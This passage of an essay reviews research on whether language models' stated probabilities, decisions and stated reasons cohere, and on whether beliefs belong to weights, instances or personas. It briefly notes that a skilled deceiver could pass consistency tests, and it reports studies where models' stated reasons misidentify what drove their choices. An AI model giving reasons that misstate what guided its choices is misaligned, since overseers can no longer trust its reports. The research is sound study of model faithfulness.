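*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, by Yamin, Tang and colleagues, provides two such tests. The researchers give a model a patient's details and ask how likely a disease is. In a separate conversation, they give it the same details and ask it to choose whether to diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer.

The sufficiency test checks whether the stated probability reflects all the information the model used. If it does, an analyst who knows the probability can't predict any better whether the patient is ill by also looking at the model's decision. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease, and 30 of them have it. In the separate conversations, it diagnoses the disease in 40 of the 100. Of those 40, 20 are ill, compared with 10 of the other 60. The probabilities are calibrated, but the model used information from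 the records in its decisions that its probabilities left out. An analyst who used both would lower her average squared error from 0.21 to 0.18, a reduction of about 13%.

The ordering test checks whether the model's decisions change with its stated probabilities. The researchers sort the cases into five groups, from the lowest stated probabilities to the highest, and count how often the model diagnosed, deferred or ruled out in each group. They then check whether any set of values for the three decisions makes the average value rise from each group to the next. If none does, no reasonable preferences could explain these decisions given these probabilities.

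A model that named random numbers and decided at random would pass the sufficiency test, because its decisions would contain no information. It would fail the other test, because its decisions would show no steady rise. Yamin and colleagues prove that a model passing both tests behaves exactly like some roughly rational decision maker who believes the stated probabilities. Such a decision maker may make random slips and be extra cautious when the odds are unclear. A skilled deceiver could also pass both tests.

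They ran the tests on structural heart disease, diabetes, and two sets of cases drawn from an expert's probability models of why a child has a fever or is crying. The table shows how much adding the decisions to the stated probability improved predictions of the true diagnosis. A perfect score is zero, and a negative number means the decisions made the predictions slightly worse.

| Task | Llama 4 Scout | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | GPT-5, high reasoning | DeepSeek R1 |
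|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 14.6% | 18.4% | 9.9% | 22.4% |
| Crying | 11.1% | 6.3% | 6.9% | −3.5% |
| Fever | 5.0% | −0.1% | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| Diabetes | 30.1% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Average | 15.2% | 6.2% | 4.9% | 5.1% |

All 16 combinations of model and task failed the sufficiency test by a more sensitive measure, and recalibrating the probabilities didn't help. The failures were about three times as large for Llama, the weakest model, as for the others. Yamin and colleagues call the discrepancies small for the strongest models, which is fair on average but understates them for heart disease.

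The models did better on the ordering test. Nine combinations clearly passed, six were compatible with decisions that sometimes stayed level as the probability rose, and only Llama on fever clearly failed. No model clearly passed on diabetes, so the zeros in that row may mean only that the decisions hardly varied.

The researchers also checked whether each model's overall probability of a disease matched the one implied by its answers for different values of another patient detail. All the models were usually much less consistent than a simple statistical program, and those that did well on the decision tests didn't reliably do well on this one. A Dutch book against a model therefore doesn't show that its stated probabilities fail to guide its decisions.

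### Sixteen questions, one number

A model can fail a sufficiency test even if it has only one credence about a patient. If it reports that credence with some random error, its decision in another conversation provides a second reading of the same credence, and the two readings together predict better than the report alone.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, by Smolin and Wilder, allows for such errors from the start. They treat the credence as a latent belief, one number between 0 and 1 for each case, and ask how well that number predicts everything the model says and chooses about the case. They took 500 cases from each of three domains:

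- **Medicine.** Does a patient from a US national health survey have chronic kidney disease?
- **Games.** Is a certain player a werewolf in a game of Werewolf, in which villagers try to work out who among them is secretly killing the others?
- **Science.** Which of two versions of a social science experiment produced the higher average response?

Each model received 16 prompts about each case. Three asked how likely the thing was, one as a number, one on a five-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and one as a choice among five ranges of probability. The other thirteen asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient or vote the player out.

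If $z$ is the latent belief about a case, the chance that the model says yes to decision prompt $j$ is

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \ln\frac{z}{1-z}.$$

The two constants are the same for every case. Together they set the belief at which the model is equally likely to say yes or no, and $\beta_j$, which must be positive, sets how sharply its decisions switch around that point. Suppose that point is 20%. With $\beta_j = 4$, the model says yes 4% of the time when its belief is 10% and 90% of the time when its belief is 30%. With $\beta_j = 1$, it says yes 31% and 63% of the time, so an observer who knew its belief would still often guess the decision wrongly.

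Smolin and Wilder estimated the constants on some of the cases and tested them on others. They inferred each latent belief from the three probability answers alone and used it to predict the thirteen decisions, then did the reverse. For the most capable models, the predictions put two cases with different answers in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Weaker models did much worse, and the scores broadly followed a general index of capability. As the latent belief rose, the weakest models' answers shifted in the right direction but noisily, while the strongest models' answers came close to switching at a fixed level of belief.

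If a model had based its stated probabilities mainly on a patient's age and its screening decisions mainly on blood pressure, predicting both would have taken two numbers rather than one. Smolin and Wilder tried a version with two latent numbers and another with more flexible curves, and neither predicted noticeably better.

Smolin and Wilder report that the best models' single stated probability captures over 90% of this predictive value, measured as improvement over chance. For example, if all the answers together order 90% of pairs correctly, which is 40 points better than guessing, the stated probability alone orders at least 86% correctly. In weak models, the stated probability was a much poorer summary of the answers.

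### Three ways to ask for the same choice

Most of the decision prompts came in matched sets that should all lead to the same choice. If $p$ is the probability that the patient has kidney disease, one set works out like this:

| Instruction | When to say yes |
|---|---|
| Screen if the probability is at least 33.3% | $p \ge 1/3$ |
| Missing a case costs twice as much as a false alarm | $2p \ge 1-p$, so $p \ge 1/3$ |
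| Accept a bet that wins 2 points if the patient is ill and loses 1 if not | $2p - (1-p) \ge 0$, so $p \ge 1/3$ |

At 25%, the expected loss is 0.5 from not screening and 0.75 from screening, and the bet loses 0.25 points on average, so the right answer under all three instructions is no. At 40%, the expected losses are 0.8 and 0.6 and the bet gains 0.2 points on average, so the right answer under all three is yes. Changing the 2 to 4, 9 or 19 lowers the probability at which the answer changes from no to yes to 20%, 10% or 5%.

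The strongest model that Smolin and Wilder examined in detail, GPT-5.6 Terra, switched close to the point specified in the instructions. Weaker models switched at different points depending on the wording, and often switched only at a higher probability when the choice was a bet. Risk aversion could explain that, so it isn't necessarily a mistake.

A model may give an event a 60% chance and still turn down a 2-to-1 bet on it. If it reliably turns down such bets until its latent belief reaches 65%, an observer can predict its choices from one number, even though it seems to have no settled credence. Smolin and Wilder think something like a belief orders the answers of many weaker models in this way, but doesn't work as a probability across different wordings. For the best models, an observer could estimate the constants from two kinds of instruction in two domains and predict choices under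 the third kind in the third domain almost as well.

This is the best evidence so far that a model's words and choices can come from one source, though it covers only yes-or-no questions that the model answers in one go. Kumaran's experiments suggest that stated confidence may be partly a readiness to stand by an answer. If so, it could agree with the model's decisions even if neither reflected an estimate of the truth.

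### Bets, reasons and secrets

Other experiments have found much less unity. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked seven models for their confidence in the answers to forecasting questions. They then showed the models the odds on a prediction market, gave them an imaginary $100 and told them to bet in line with their beliefs. A model that gives an event a 60% chance when the market gives it 80% should bet against it, because a ticket that pays $1 if the event doesn't happen costs 20 cents and is worth 40 cents by the model's estimate.

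No model's bets agreed with its confidence more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models usually bet on the side their confidence didn't favour. Six of the seven models could do the arithmetic, since they always picked the right side when the bet was on a fair coin. The models also usually stayed on the same side when the researchers changed how much weight the models should give to large losses.

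The models stated their confidence before seeing the market price, which is itself evidence. A model that started at 60% and moved part of the way towards a market price of 80% would still be below the market and should still bet against the event. It would have no reason to prefer either side only if it moved all the way to 80%. Ordinary learning from the price can therefore explain smaller bets more easily than bets on the wrong side.

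The same models did somewhat better in two other experiments. They were more likely to look up a trivia answer when they were unsure of it. They were also more likely to defend an answer they were sure of when a user called it wrong. Both links were moderate, and better-calibrated models were hardly more consistent. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, the models that kept answering despite heavy penalties lost far more than they would have by applying a simple rule to their own stated confidence.

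Pal and colleagues used models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the gradient that Smolin and Wilder found may account for part of the disagreement, but the difference in scoring accounts for more. Smolin and Wilder let each prompt have its own switching point, so a model that accepts bets only at overly favorable odds can still score well. Pal and colleagues count a bet on the wrong side as a failure even if the model makes the same mistake every time.

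Models' choices match their stated probabilities better than their stated reasons. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had small and mid-sized models choose between pairs of drugs, policies or software products. Each option was low, medium or high on each of four qualities, such as a drug's safety and efficacy. The models also named the quality that mattered most. The researchers used 400 choices on each topic to work out how much weight a model gave each quality, then used those weights to predict its choices on 100 new pairs.

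The predictions were right 80.4% of the time, but the model named the most influential quality in only 61.0% of cases. It named the wrong one 42% of the time when two qualities had nearly equal influence, compared with 11% when one was far ahead. In 314 cases where the named quality differed from the one identified by the weights, removing the named quality changed the choice 36% of the time, while removing the other changed it 59% of the time. The stated reasons were somewhat informative, but an analyst who recorded them as an explanation of the choice would often have recorded the wrong one.

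A model may say "I have chosen" without having settled on a choice. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, gave a model ten numbers and told it to choose one secretly and answer yes-or-no questions about it. After each answer, they copied the conversation and asked the copy which number it had chosen. The answer from GPT-4o's copies changed on 43% of turns, or 23% when the game used ten objects or creatures instead of numbers. Nearly every game with every model contained at least one change, though most of the models could play without openly contradicting themselves. The changes stopped being a problem only when the chosen item was written in the conversation.

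These models are now old, and a secret number is an unusual kind of belief, since nothing outside the model makes one number correct. A model can fail to keep to an arbitrary choice and still reach the same view of a dam gate each time it reads the engineer's report. But the game does show that a model can give a series of consistent answers without having settled on a choice.

A model's probabilities can also move because it reads its own earlier answers. Someone who is 60% sure of an answer shouldn't expect to become more or less sure by repeating guesses to herself. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, had Llama 3.1 8B list many answers in a row to the same multiple-choice question and tracked the probability of each option. On average the probabilities drifted over about the first five answers and then settled. When the researchers began the list with five answers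 from separate conversations, most of the drift disappeared. The request is odd, and a small model may have been writing a list that looked plausible, so the result is better evidence about repeating a question within one conversation than about ordinary use.

A model can also be easily swayed from an answer it gives consistently. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, collected 995 questions that a Qwen model had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. After they added misleading context, such as other AI agents agreeing on a wrong answer, the model got only 33.8% right. Its answers held up better when it also answered related questions correctly. Deferring to several confident witnesses can be rational, but 30 identical answers evidently don't show how firmly a model holds a belief.

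### Weights, instance or persona?

Smolin and Wilder's 16 answers about a patient came from separate prompts, so when one answer helped to predict another, an observer was using what one instance said to forecast what a different instance would do. Two doctors from the same medical school might agree just as well about a patient they had both examined, and nobody would conclude that they were one person. The number that predicts all 16 answers reflects what the instances share, which is the weights and the patient's record. Most philosophers who have considered the question deny that the belief belongs to the weights, though the instances' shared weights might suggest that it does.

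In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers thinks that what we talk to has "quasi-beliefs" and is tied to a single conversation. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) sets out his case against the weights being what holds these quasi-beliefs. A model in this sense is an abstract mathematical function. It doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves so differently in different conversations that no one set of beliefs would describe it. The hardware is also a poor candidate, because successive replies in one conversation may come from computers in different states, and one chip may serve many conversations at once.

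The remaining candidate for the belief's holder is the instance. Chalmers extends the instance to a "thread", so that a conversation keeps a single holder even if the company switches it to another model halfway through. Beckmann and Butlin would say that the switch creates a new holder, because the new model has to read the whole transcript and form its own internal states.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch rejects all of these. He argues that only the transcript and the weights connect one step of the computation to the next, and that this is too little to make a lasting believer. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the model also uses the internal states it computed for earlier words. In a model the size of Llama 3 70B, the computation for the 101st word or word-piece can draw on 64,000 separate channels from the first hundred. When researchers asked Claude for a line rhyming with "He saw a carrot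 and had to grab it", a feature representing "rabbit" became active before the line began and steered the line towards that word. If a different model took over after the opening words, "His hunger", it might never reach "rabbit".

This is a good reply to the claim that each step starts from the text alone. But a computer can rebuild those internal states almost exactly from the transcript and the weights, and companies routinely do this when they move a conversation to another server. So Birch can still say that the transcript and weights already determine everything that connects the steps. Whether that rules out a lasting believer depends on how much it matters that the states can be rebuilt, and the experiments can't settle that.

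The AI researcher Murray Shanahan and others have described a language model as playing characters. It can play a physician, a villain or a conspiracy theorist as the text requires, but is itself quite unlike any of them. If that is right, a probability belongs at most to a character, which may last no longer than the scene. This would also explain the guessing game, since an actor playing someone with a secret number only has to give answers that such a person might give. Shanahan has since suggested that a model's "I" may refer to different things in different contexts.

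Beckmann and Butlin think this underrates some of the characters. Post-training makes one of them, the helpful assistant, far more likely than the rest, and researchers can find it inside the model. In one study, three models answered questions as 275 characters, from analyst to ghost, and in each model the patterns of activity differed mainly in how far the character was from the assistant. Beckmann and Butlin therefore add two candidates for the believer. It could be the part of a conversation in which one persona is active, or it could be the machinery behind a persona wherever it appears, so that the assistant in a million conversations would be one believer.

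Their own small experiment gives personas some support. In a conversation that had led Qwen 3 32B to talk as if it were conscious, they altered the stored internal states for its earlier replies without changing the text. Asked ten times who it was, the unaltered model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, while the altered one called itself a language model every time. One objection is that the new persona inherits everything the old one learned in the conversation. The railway worker Phineas Gage's character changed after an iron rod went through his brain, but people generally consider him the same man, partly because he kept his memories.

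Anyone eliciting a model's credences needs to know whether changing its persona changes what it takes to be true. Beckmann and Butlin cite one study in which the internal direction that separates true from false changed with the persona. In another, playing a historical figure left the model's representation of truth largely intact, while training that made the model broadly malicious changed it more. They conclude that many roles are shallow and sit on top of a deeper persona. A prompt that begins "You are a malware analyst" probably creates a shallow role, which would be consistent with the small differences between personas on expert panels.

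*The Artificial Self* argues that the instance, the model and the persona are all coherent places to draw the boundary of an AI's self. An analyst doesn't have to choose one for every purpose, but she needs to know whether the 30% she elicited would change in a new conversation.

### Branching a conversation

Smolin and Wilder asked Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 to reason about how likely something was, without requiring a number. They sampled five lines of reasoning for each of 30 cases in each domain. After each line of reasoning, they made five copies of the conversation and asked for a probability in each.

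About half the variance among the 25 answers to a case came from which line of reasoning the model happened to produce. If the answers typically differed from their overall average by 10 percentage points, the average answer for each line of reasoning would typically differ from that overall average by about 7 points. Answers from copies that shared a line of reasoning would also typically differ from their own average by about 7 points.

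In a larger version, they sampled 20 lines of reasoning for each case and gave all 16 prompts to copies of each line. An observer could predict decisions fairly well using probabilities from a different line of reasoning, but could usually predict them better, and sometimes much better, using probabilities from the same one. So part of what we might call the model's credence was already in the weights and the text of the case, and part formed as an instance reasoned.

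Neither model was among the strongest that Smolin and Wilder tested. The share of one half also doesn't measure how large the variation was. A model whose answers ran from 29% to 31% could have the same share as one whose answers ran from 10% to 50%, but only with the second would the analyst have reason to worry about which line of reasoning she got.

### Human experts make up numbers too

The hydrologist may never have considered how likely the reservoir is to fall below 40% until the analyst asked her. She forms an estimate by thinking about dry summers and the company's pumps, and she might have given a different number if she had thought of the pumps first. Reviews of belief elicitation in people, which Yamin and colleagues cite, warn that asking can shape the belief, and that nobody can check the result directly because beliefs are unobservable. Researchers often judge a method by how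 well the elicited beliefs predict what people do next, which is also how Smolin and Wilder judge models.

Asking people what they believe can also change what they do later. A subject who tells an experimenter what she expects her opponent to do may then play differently because she said it. Something similar happens with models. When Pal and colleagues had open models add a confidence level to their answers, the models' later willingness to change those answers matched their confidence better on both measures, though only slightly on one. As Smolin and Wilder point out, people also contradict themselves when a question is reworded, and their stated probabilities break the axioms. If such failures ruled out belief, people would have few beliefs about anything uncertain.

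A model differs in what an analyst can do to it. Yamin and colleagues rely on being able to ask for its decision in a new conversation, where it can't adjust that decision to match a probability it gave earlier.

The analyst can also copy a model partway through its reasoning, which makes it harder to say what the model believes. If the hydrologist says 30% in the morning and 40% in the afternoon, she has changed her mind, and her view is now 40%. But if two copies of a model reach 30% and 40%, neither answer replaces the other. No later self chooses between them unless the analyst shows both answers to a third instance, which may reach yet another number.

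A model can also speak as someone else, which makes the comparison with people less clear. A hydrologist who argues the developer's side in a rehearsal still has her own opinion, and the analyst can ask for it afterwards. The analyst can also remove the role from a model's prompt, but the answer then comes from a new instance speaking as the assistant, a character that the model's developer also trained it to play.
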